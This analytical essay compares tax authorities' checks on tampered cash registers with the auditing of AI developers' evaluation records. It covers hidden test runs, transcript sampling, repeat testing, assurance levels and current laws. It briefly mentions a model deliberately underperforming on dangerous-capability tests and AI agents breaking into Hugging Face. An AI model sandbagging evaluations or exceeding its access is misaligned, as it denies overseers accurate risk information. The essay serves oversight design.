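Approved software cannot reveal a sale or a test run that bypassed it, so someone independent has to compare the records with other evidence. For AI evaluations, they can also rerun some of the tests.

### How tax inspectors check a till

An inspection can start with a customer's bill. Revenu Québec's *Example of a bill in the restaurant sector* shows a QR code with a web address, the time the agency processed the sale, and a transaction number that the agency sent to the till. If a restaurant invented the number, an inspector would find no matching sale in the agency's files.

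Since 2018, German inspectors have been able to visit businesses unannounced to check how they record cash. Finanzministerium Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's *Information für Angehörige der steuerberatenden Berufe zur Durchführung von Kassen-Nachschauen* (2019), a state finance ministry's leaflet for tax advisers, describes the procedure:

1. The inspector enters the public part of the shop without showing identification, watches how staff use the till and may make a test purchase.
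2. Before asking for records or entering private rooms, the inspector shows an official pass and a written order.
3. The inspector examines the till's records and can demand a copy that a computer can analyse.
4. The inspector can ask the owner to count the cash and writes down the result.
5. If something looks wrong, the inspector can begin a full audit immediately, without the usual advance notice.

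The inspector may already have a receipt by the time the owner learns of the inspection. The owner can object on the spot, but the inspection continues.

Tax auditors also compare recorded sales with the goods a business bought. The OECD calls this volume control. Suppose a restaurant starts the month with 20 bottles of wine, buys 100 and has 10 left at the end. It has used 110 bottles, enough for 550 glasses at five per bottle. If the till shows only 430, the owner has to explain the other 120. Breakages and generous pouring could account for some of them. Auditors can also check whether the records show more cash being paid out of the till than was in it, which would point to unrecorded income.

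When the figures don't add up, forensic specialists copy the till's storage using equipment that prevents changes to the original. They look for sales files altered at unusual times. They may also compare a file's current size with the size recorded in an old antivirus log, since a difference can show that the contents changed. Running a copy of the till program on another computer has revealed hidden functions in several cases.

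### Faster inspections, but often too few

Auditing a restaurant in Quebec took 70 hours before the sealed recording modules and three hours afterwards, according to the OECD's 2017 report. Inspections rose from 120 to 8,000 a year. If these figures describe the same kind of visit, the staff time the agency spent on inspections also rose, from 8,400 hours a year to 24,000.

Many of the visits were probably narrower than the old audits. Revenu Québec's *A $160 million increase in self-assessed revenues* counts 15,956 inspections between September 2010 and October 2012, or about 7,400 a year. They led to 3,765 statements of offence, 52% of them for missing bills, bills produced without the module or badly kept registers. An inspector can find such offences without working out the restaurant's true income.

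Training also helped. British tax auditors took a three-day course on getting information from tills, including how to reprogram one to print reports of suppressed sales. In one local project, the training led to tax assessments in 68% of audited cases. If the auditors picked businesses they already suspected, that figure overstates how common the fraud was.

Germany has struggled to inspect enough businesses. Its federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, reported in 2025 that the target was to inspect 2.4% of businesses a year, or about 190,000. The states never inspected more than about 15,000 a year between 2018 and 2023. Even at the target rate, a business could expect an inspection only once every 42 years. Some states also carried out "light" inspections, in which officials noted the basic facts but did not check receipts or analyse the till's data.

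Inspections rose to 19,080 in 2024, according to the Bundesregierung's *Erfassung elektronischer Aufzeichnungssysteme mit Technischer Sicherheitseinrichtung nach § 146a der Abgabenordnung* (2026), a government answer to parliament. With 7.8 million businesses, that is still an average of about one visit per business every 400 years. Many of these businesses take little cash, so those that take a lot may be inspected more often.

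Austria shows why inspections matter even when every till signs its sales. A member of parliament asked about owners who save a snapshot of the till's computer and later restore it. Such an owner could save a snapshot before lunch, serve customers, restore the snapshot and re-enter only some of the sales. Marterbauer (2026), the finance minister, replied that the signature chain and customers' duty to take receipts ensure that such tampering is detected. But someone has to compare those receipts with the journal, and Austria's cash-register checks fell from 34,506 in 2019 to 13,290 in 2025.

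An AI authority would oversee so few frontier developers that it could inspect each one every year and again before major releases. The greater risk would be a "light" inspection, in which the auditor reads the developer's policies and system card but never opens the logs.

### An order of work for the auditor

Suppose the developer from the earlier example submits one run in which its model solved 14 of 100 dangerous tasks, just below the level that would require stronger safeguards. An auditor could work through the following steps:

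1. Copy the log, then check its signatures, links and counters against the fingerprints held outside the company.
2. Compare the register of runs with the developer's computing use and its records of who loaded the model.
3. Choose transcripts at random and read them.
4. Mark the answers in those transcripts again without seeing the original marks.
5. Repeat chosen tasks on the same model.
6. Give the model tasks that the developer has not seen.
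7. Interview staff about anything that doesn't fit.

The auditor copies the log first, before anyone can alter it during the audit. This first step also takes the least work, because software can check thousands of signatures in seconds. Most interviews come last, when the auditor can ask about particular entries, but a short conversation at the start helps identify all the relevant machines. Tax auditors similarly look round a shop for old tills that the owner says are no longer in use.

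The auditor can also make the equivalent of a test purchase by asking an engineer to run ten harmless tasks, then checking that the run appears in the register, the transcripts and the computing records. If the run is missing from any of these, other runs could be missing too. Because the engineer knows the auditor is watching, this mainly tests the equipment. For a covert check, the auditor can run the outside statistical test on the public service under another name.

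### Comparing the register with computing use

Computing use can reveal missing runs, much as wine purchases reveal missing sales. Suppose one run of the 100 tasks uses about 200 million tokens, and the register lists four runs of the new model, including three development runs. The four runs should have used about 800 million tokens. If the servers processed 1.4 billion tokens for that model over the same period, the auditor needs an explanation for the other 600 million, which is enough for three more runs.

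There may be an innocent explanation, such as engineers repeating tasks after a crash or other staff trying out a new model. The auditor would therefore look at who sent the requests and when. Thousands of short requests from many accounts suggest ordinary use, whereas three blocks of 200 million tokens from one account on three successive nights look much more like test runs.

Brundage and colleagues call this kind of checking compute accounting and consider it technically difficult. They expect auditors at the lower levels of assurance to take many claims about computing use on trust. Evaluations are especially hard to check because they can use little computing compared with a company's other work. On servers that also handle public requests, 600 million tokens might fall within normal day-to-day variation.

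The comparison is easier if the developer runs its evaluations on separate machines. The auditor can also check who loaded the weights, since an unreleased model should have few users. The storage system records each time somebody copies the weights to a server, and the scheduling software records the jobs on that server. If the weights were on a server for nine hours with no registered run, the auditor can investigate what the server was doing during that time.

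If different teams maintain the storage records, the scheduling records and the register, an engineer would need help to falsify all three consistently. Management could still order every team to falsify its records. The auditor could then check outside evidence such as cloud bills, or search forensically for deleted files, old backups and logs whose size has changed.

### How many transcripts to read

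If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of the records in a log are false, an auditor who checks a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^59) of finding at least one false record. If only one record in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to about 6%. These figures assume that the log is much larger than the sample and that the auditor recognises every false record.

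| Share of false records | Chance that 59 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

At 20 minutes per transcript, reading 59 would take about 20 hours and reading 2,995 about 1,000 hours. An AI model from another company could read the rest and pass suspicious ones to the auditor.

Sampling is also less effective when forgeries are hard to recognise. If 5% of the transcripts are false but the auditor recognises only half of the false ones, the chance that 59 checks expose the fraud falls from 95% to about 78%. The auditor would need 119 checks to bring it back to 95%.

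Altering five transcripts would be enough to lower the decisive run's score from 19 to 14. If the log contains 12,500 transcripts, a random sample of 59 would have only about a 2% chance of including any of the five. The auditor should therefore read all 100 transcripts from the decisive run and sample the rest of the log.

The developer must not be able to predict the sample. The auditor should draw it only after an outsider holds the log's fingerprint. Otherwise, the developer could alter the chosen transcripts before the auditor reads them. The auditor can also look at suspicious entries, such as runs that stopped early or answers that were regraded. But their error rate is a poor estimate of the rate in the rest of the log, so the auditor should report the two groups separately.

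Regrading the answers can reveal problems that reading the records alone would miss. If human experts find that five answers marked as failures were correct, the score rises from 14 to 19 and the developer needs the stronger safeguards. All five mistakes helped the developer, but this does not prove fraud, because an overly strict grader would also mark correct answers as failures. The auditor should check whether the same grader was also too strict in tests where the developer wanted a high score.

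### When a repeat gives a different score

If the random seed came from an outside register, the auditor can re-check the original answers token by token. Repeating the test with new random numbers shows whether the original score was typical. The new score will usually differ a little, so the auditor has to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable.

For a model with a success rate of p, tested n times by the developer and m times by the auditor, about 95% of honest repeats should differ by no more than

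1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m))

The figure 1.96 comes from the bell curve, where 95% of results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. If the success rate is 20% and both sides make 100 attempts, the tolerance is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.11

or 11 percentage points. If the developer reported 14 and the auditor gets 20, the difference of six is therefore no evidence of tampering.

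| Attempts by each side | Tolerance at a 20% success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 points |
| 400 | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points |
| 2,500 | 2.2 points |

Extra attempts by the auditor can reduce the tolerance only so far. If the auditor makes 1,000 attempts but the developer made only 100, the tolerance is still about 8 points, because the developer's score from so few attempts is uncertain.

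The authority can still use those 1,000 attempts to determine whether the model needs safeguards. If 200 succeed, the model is clearly above the 15% threshold, and the authority can require safeguards without proving that anyone falsified the original run.

The formula treats all tasks as equally difficult. When both sides use the same tasks, the scores should usually be closer than it predicts, and comparing the results task by task is more informative. Suppose the auditor's run solves all 14 tasks that the developer's run solved, plus six more. If the changes were due only to chance, each would be equally likely to go either way, so the probability of six improvements out of six is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. Suppose instead that ten tasks changed from failure to success and four from success to failure. The scores are still 14 and 20, but chance would produce a split at least this favourable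 to the auditor's run about 9% of the time.

These probabilities can mislead if the auditor repeated the run because its score looked suspiciously low. An unusually low score is probably partly due to bad luck, so a repeat will tend to be higher even if the developer was honest. Auditors should therefore choose some runs at random. They should also treat a surprising result as a reason for another repeat, because about one in 20 comparisons will fall outside a 95% tolerance even without tampering.

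### Unseen tasks and staff interviews

The auditor needs new tasks to check whether the model has already learned the answers to the developer's own tasks, because repeating those tasks cannot show this. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 public coding tasks and 62 of 100 new ones. The formula gives a tolerance of about 13 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 18-point difference.

If the developer's model does worse on the new tasks than on the public ones, the new tasks may simply be harder. To find out, the auditor can give both sets to several other models. If those models do equally well on both, the developer's model has probably seen the public tasks or something very similar. On a test for dangerous abilities, the auditor should also check whether the model does worse on familiar tasks than on new ones, which could mean that it recognised the familiar test and deliberately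 underperformed.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work where the developer cannot watch the tests, so that the developer cannot prepare its next model for the same questions. Without such protection, the auditor needs new questions each time.

Interviews can provide explanations that are missing from the records. In a tax audit, staff describe how they use the till and who is responsible for each task. An evaluation auditor could ask an engineer why a run stopped after 60 tasks, then separately ask the colleague who approved the restart. If their accounts differ, one of them may have forgotten what happened, but the auditor now knows which hour of the log to examine. Staff also need a protected way to contact the auditor later, since few will accuse their employer in front of a manager.

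If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors may do. They also want a fair way to settle disputes between auditors and developers.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can follow this procedure only as far as access, time and money allow. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in all three, though the cost estimates are very uncertain.

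| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000-600,000 | Several versions of a model through queries, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, computing records and staff from several teams | Hidden runs, sophisticated fraud and problems outside the sample |
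| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, detailed logs, full computing accounts and any internal process | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the company, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

Most of the seven steps belong at level 2, where auditors repeat a sample of the developer's tests and can detect selectively chosen results. Auditors at this level still assume that the sampled records are representative and that the developer is not actively deceiving them. If an auditor checks 59 random transcripts and finds nothing wrong, the sample supports the claim that fewer than 5% are false. It does not rule out five well-chosen forgeries or a run that was never logged.

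Auditors need the computing accounts of level 3 to rule out large hidden runs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

The audit framework places tamper-evident logging at level 4 because the logging is meant to cover the company's whole infrastructure. A signed log of evaluation runs alone is a much smaller project, and a developer could provide one for a level 2 audit. This would not raise the audit to level 4, but it would make later changes to the sampled records harder to hide.

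### What outside evaluators could see in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access, which means that they could send questions to a model and read its answers. They distinguish this from three deeper kinds:

- grey-box access, which reveals some of the model's internal calculations
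- "de facto" white-box access, which lets an evaluator run any process on the model without copying its weights
- white-box access, which reveals everything

They preferred evaluations at the developer's premises but considered them unfeasible at the time.

According to Brundage and colleagues, some recent assessments had reached level 1, the peak of current practice, by January 2026. Evaluators with more access than ordinary users usually had individual contracts, whose terms were rarely public. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used protected Nvidia processors to test a system that lets each side in an evaluation keep its secrets from the other, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

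Evaluators did important work with limited access later in 2026. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, and Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra. Such work corresponds to steps five and six of the procedure, in which outsiders run their own tests, and it can expose a dangerous ability that the developer missed or concealed.

The other steps depend on the developer's records. All four kinds of access that Tlaie and Farrell describe concern the model, so an auditor who examined every weight might still see only nine of the developer's ten test runs. Access to the run register, the computing records and a sample of transcripts would fill much of this gap without exposing the weights. A developer that considers white-box access too risky could still let an auditor inspect its evaluation records on its premises.

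## Setting legal duties, penalties and the auditor's independence

German law lets tax inspectors enter a shop unannounced, whereas an AI auditor usually sees only what the developer has contractually agreed to show. Most fiscal controls rely on legal duties backed by penalties. As of December 2026, evaluation records depend on a mixture of voluntary promises and new laws, several of which mainly concern published summaries.

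### Offences for suppliers as well as shopkeepers

Hidden sales are hard to prove, but an inspector can see at once that a bill or a recording device is missing. Tax laws therefore make a missing bill or device an offence in itself.

Ireland applied the same idea to fraud tools in 2011, making it an offence to possess or use a program that alters stored records in order to evade tax, and a separate offence to supply one. The OECD gives the maximum penalties as a fine of EUR 5,000 and 12 months in prison after a summary trial, or a fine of EUR 126,970 and five years in prison for serious cases. Prosecutors must still prove the purpose, but they don't have to reconstruct the deleted sales.

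The Irish offences cover only programs that change data "without preserving the original data". A till can therefore have a correction function as long as it keeps the original entry. A law on evaluation records could use the same test. An engineer could then regrade an answer or exclude a broken sample, but would commit an offence by using a tool to erase the original result with the intent to mislead an auditor.

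Making supply an offence also changes what investigators can do. The OECD reports that several tax authorities use undercover operations and that investigators may buy technical manuals anonymously. If an investigator poses as a restaurant owner and a dealer offers a zapper, the offer can be evidence even if no sales have been hidden yet. In some countries, privacy law may keep such evidence out of court. A raid on a supplier can also produce a client list, which auditors can use to decide which shops to visit next.

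AI evaluation has no comparable network of dealers to infiltrate, but an offence that covers suppliers could still matter if outside contractors build evaluation software for several companies.

Tax authorities also use gentler methods. Ireland sent letters and a leaflet to shop owners, till suppliers and their trade associations explaining each group's legal duties. Many countries let taxpayers come forward and correct their returns, and Canada publicised its zapper cases, sometimes while officers were still carrying out searches. Austria let businesses immediately deduct the full price of a new or converted till and paid them a premium of 200 euros per till. An AI authority could similarly pay part of the cost of a signing module for small developers, though frontier developers have little need for the subsidy.

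### Quebec's fines and hotline

Quebec has a detailed scale of fines. The table draws on Revenu Québec's *Penalties, Fines and Other Sanctions in the Restaurant Sector* and covers restaurants that are registered for sales tax and use the online system.

| Offence | Fine in Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Not giving the customer a proper bill | 300 to 5,000, rising to 50,000 for repeat offences |
| Having no certified system, or not sending transactions | 2,000 to 100,000, with up to six months in prison |
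| Refusing to show an inspector the till's user report | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Giving inaccurate or incomplete information in that report | 2,500 to 250,000 |

The agency can also suspend or revoke a restaurant's sales tax registration, which may frighten an owner more than a fine.

In Quebec, the maximum fine for an incomplete user report is 25 times the maximum for refusing to show one, so an owner with something to hide might prefer to refuse. The risk is tolerable there because the agency already receives each transaction and can check its own records. An auditor of AI evaluations may have no other copy of the evaluation log, so the penalty for refusing to produce it should be at least as large as the penalty for producing a false one.

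Restaurants' fines were much smaller than the maximums. Between September 2010 and October 2012, Quebec obtained 2,200 convictions and levied CAD 1,335,400 in fines, according to Global News' *New tax data collection initiative nets extra $160 million for Revenu Quebec*. That averages about CAD 607 per conviction, less than the CAD 780 or more that a recording module cost. Another 1,433 cases ended in a warning.

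The chance of getting caught was probably the stronger deterrent, since inspectors served about 24 statements of offence for every 100 inspections. Calls from the public to the agency's telephone hotline helped inspectors choose where to look. By the end of October 2012, the hotline had produced 2,518 cases, which the agency handled as a priority. If a similar hotline took reports of missing evaluation runs, the most likely callers would be the developer's own staff.

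### The White House accord

In the United States, the newest commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

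1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those the companies have now accepted. Each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one just by signing a contract.

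The January board review is even less binding, because the White House says each company "will aim to" have its independent committee meet by the end of the month (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

Neither the four layers nor the deadlines require developers to keep evaluation logs or open them to the auditor. A developer could delete its autumn test runs before an auditor is hired on 31 December without breaking any promise. Wheeler (2026) points out in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord also lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could therefore have a thorough cybersecurity audit that excludes its evaluation records.

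The accord sets no penalty for false statements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. According to Mascellino, the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Under existing law, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can face up to five years in prison, but a false statement to a private auditor may not be covered.

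### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a fiscal law. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must also evaluate those models and document their attempts to make them misbehave. The Act does not require regular outside audits, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

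Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a formal request. The same maximum applies if the developer refuses the request, which avoids the gap in Quebec's scale. If the Commission asked for every run of a weapons test and the developer sent nine out of ten, the answer would be incomplete and would break the law even if all nine logs were genuine. The Commission needs to prove only negligence, not intent.

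A request for "the evaluation results" might produce only the results the developer chose to rely on. A request for the complete register of runs, including aborted ones, would be much harder to answer selectively, but it works only if the developer keeps such a register.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories keep descriptions and results of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Their reports to the AI Office include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and they provide more if the office asks. If 5% of the transcripts were false, a random sample of five would have only about a 23% chance of including a false one. The developer also draws the sample itself, so the office cannot tell whether it was random.

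The code also calls for independent external evaluators. Signatories need not use them if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception is understandable while the market for evaluators is small, but it gives developers little reason to help that market grow.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to use any. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of risks from models it uses internally. If it redacts a published document, it must keep the full version for five years, but this duty doesn't cover the test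 logs behind the document.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. To win a case about a hidden run, the state would probably need the run's log, which the law does not require the developer to keep.

New York nearly enacted a stricter rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and to keep the records for five years after the model left service. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments, which replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation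 and $3 million for later ones.

| Instrument | Records the developer must keep | Who sees them | Independent check | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None specified | Not specified | Auditor of the company's controls, with no date for finishing | No penalty in the accord |
| EU AI Act | Documentation, including evaluation results | The AI Office, on request | Possible evaluation by the Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million |
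| EU code of practice | Evaluation descriptions and results, for ten years | The AI Office, with samples | External evaluators, with exceptions | Possible fine under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Full versions of redacted documents, for five years | The public sees summaries | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | None required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

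The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would instead have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Developers would have to give the department information such as code and weights on request, and those that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Government testing would reduce the need to trust a developer's log, although it could not show what the developer's own staff had found earlier. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

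### When a fine is large enough

A penalty deters a developer that weighs only money if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of getting caught, F is the fine and G is what the developer gains from the false record. Suppose the developer in the earlier example would save $10 million by hiding its high-scoring runs and avoiding the stronger safeguards. With a fine of $1 million, hiding them pays even if the developer is certain to get caught.

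Under the EU's rules, a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million. It would then lose money on average if the chance of detection were above 1.7%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the Commission fined it a tenth of that, the chance of detection would have to be above 17%, which is hard to achieve without access to the run register and the computing records.

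The calculation leaves out lost customers, lawsuits and the shame of exposure, which could matter more than a California fine. It also assumes that the company acts as one person. An engineer who deletes a run under pressure from a manager will not pay the company's fine and may not know about it. Quebec and Ireland can send individuals to prison for some offences. A milder option for AI would be for a named executive to sign a statement that the register contains every run, so that somebody has a personal reason to check.

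Refusing to count an evaluation with an incomplete record requires neither proof of intent nor a court case. But this works only where the law makes a release depend on an evaluation, which neither the accord nor the state laws do.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. A developer can therefore ask several firms what they would want to see and choose the least demanding. It can also drop an auditor that reports bad news. There are so few frontier developers that losing one as a client could seriously hurt a specialist firm.

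*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team check their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it cannot show which mattered most.

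Results just below a limit should also interest an AI auditor, such as a developer's score of 14 against a threshold of 15. An authority could copy the Gujarat scheme by charging every developer a fee, assigning auditors from an approved list and repeating part of each audit. With only a handful of developers and not many more qualified auditors, random assignment would often select a firm that had recently worked for the developer. Regular rotation among firms without such ties might work better.

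Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable opinion. They would also require a cooling-off period for staff who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, and they call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them.

### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

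Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. In one of Desai's examples, an evaluator reviews controls that it helped to design. In another, customers mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system.

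Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before the work begins and an independent review of each assessor's quality. These rules would help with evaluation records. For example, an auditor that built a developer's harness should not then decide whether the harness keeps an accurate log. The work also requires an evaluator's understanding of how models behave and a traditional auditor's skill in testing internal controls and evidence, and few firms are likely to have enough of both.

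Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. For evaluation records, it could re-examine a sample of finished audits to check whether the auditor had compared the run register with the computing records.

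Many of the people calling for such rules would profit from them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This is plausible, but the writer works in that market. Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, encourage boards to oversee AI more actively. They write for EY, which sells both audits and consulting, and a firm that advises a board on its controls has a conflict of interest if it later audits them. Staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and of UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, contributed to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

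Their criticism of the accord seems right, and anyone can check that the definitions are missing. Their remedies need more caution, because accreditation keeps out careless firms but can also keep out cheap and new ones. France had only two accredited certifiers when it briefly made certificates compulsory for till software. An authority should therefore write the entry requirements itself, or at least include people who neither sell nor buy audits in writing them.

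### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even a well-chosen auditor depends on staff who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cites reports by 2 October that some sensitive material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. Both sides then gave public accounts.

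Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over the way he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

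OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Its 9 October statement described a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The company did not say publicly what information the researchers had shared or which rule they had broken.

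Outsiders cannot tell which of these accounts is right without seeing the messages and the policy. A developer has legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them while acting in good faith. But whoever was right, an engineer who knows about an unregistered run has seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over outside contacts, and may decide to say nothing to the next auditor. The researchers warned that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement at the company.

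Whistleblower laws offer only partial protection. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who work on serious safety risks and who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act, but that list does not include outside evaluators, even those the developer has hired. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, which is of little use if management ordered the deletion. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports to federal authorities and Congress, but it too had not become law when the OpenAI dispute began.

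The developer and the auditor could prevent some of these disputes by agreeing on written rules before an audit starts. The rules would list the kinds of records staff may discuss without asking permission, including the run register, aborted runs and changes to graders. They would also list the details, such as weights or working attack code, that staff must remove or show only on the premises. If the developer later accused an employee of telling the auditor too much, someone outside the company could compare the disclosure with the rules before the developer dismissed anyone.

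## Judging whether the fiscal controls worked

Most tax authorities that made secured tills compulsory have reported large gains. The OECD collected many of the figures in 2017. Revenu Québec announced its first-year result in February 2013, and its *Tax Evasion in the Restaurant Sector* gives a later total.

| Place | Reported result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec | CAD 160 million more self-assessed revenue in the first year; CAD 1.2 billion recovered by March 2016; over CAD 2.5 billion since the measures began | The agency's totals, with no method given |
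| Sweden | SEK 3 billion a year in extra VAT and income tax | An estimate, with no method given |
| Belgium | 8% more restaurant sales reported | First comparisons of sales before and after installation |
| Hungary | 15% more VAT in the sectors concerned | Change after the first year |
| Rwanda | 20% more VAT on sales by 2015 | Change after tills arrived in March 2013 |
| Austria | EUR 300 million, against a forecast of EUR 900 million | The finance ministry's indirect estimate from VAT receipts |

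### Testing the totals

Quebec's first-year figure is the easiest to interpret. It covers tax that restaurants themselves declared after the sealed modules became compulsory in November 2011, and it equals 38% of the CAD 420 million that the agency thought it was losing each year.

The later totals are vaguer. If the first year brought in CAD 160 million, the agency must have recovered about CAD 300 million a year from then until March 2016. The increase may mean that restaurants became more honest, but "recovered" may also include money from audits. The gains seem to have slowed after March 2016. The page that gives the CAD 2.5 billion total also mentions a change to the system in November 2023. If the total is that recent, the agency has recovered only about CAD 170 million a year since 2016.

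All such totals depend on what businesses would have paid without the devices. Imagine a sector that pays CAD 1 billion a year in tax, with payments growing by 3% a year because of inflation and new customers. An agency that compared each year with the last year before the devices were introduced would count CAD 30 million of extra tax in the first year and CAD 468 million over five years, even if no business had become more honest. Revenu Québec may have corrected for growth, but it does not explain its calculation.

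Governments also made other changes when they introduced the devices. Quebec carried out thousands of inspections and opened a hotline. According to Belgium's finance ministry, SPF Finances, the government there introduced the tills after cutting VAT in restaurants and hotels from 21% to 12% in 2010, and accompanied them with a series of social measures. A lower tax rate makes hiding sales less profitable, so the tills may not account for all of the 8% rise.

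Sweden's estimate works out to about SEK 22,000 (EUR 2,200) for each of its 135,000 tills. That is plausible given that Swedish auditors had found EUR 75,000 in unpaid tax per audit, but the comparison doesn't show that the estimate is correct.

### What Austria got

Austria's government budgeted for EUR 900 million from compulsory tills in 2016 but received about EUR 300 million, according to *Verschleppte Registrierpflicht* (Staudacher, 2017) in the newspaper Kurier. The finance ministry partly blamed a court ruling that had delayed the start from January to May. If the money had come in evenly over the year, the four-month delay would account for EUR 300 million, or half of the shortfall.

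For 2017, the ministry expected EUR 1.3 billion in extra VAT from the tills and other measures. Friedrich Schneider, an economist who studies the shadow economy, thought the forecasts were exaggerated and predicted at most EUR 200 million in extra revenue.

The ministry's later evaluation also put the gain from the tills at EUR 300 million. But it still used the planned EUR 900 million when calculating the cost of the whole tax reform, according to the *Bericht über die Wirkungsorientierte Folgenabschätzung 2020* (2021) by the Budgetdienst, the Austrian parliament's budget office. The ministry argued that its estimates for individual measures must have been right because the annual budgets had come out roughly as planned. That does not follow, because one tax can fall short while another brings in more than expected.

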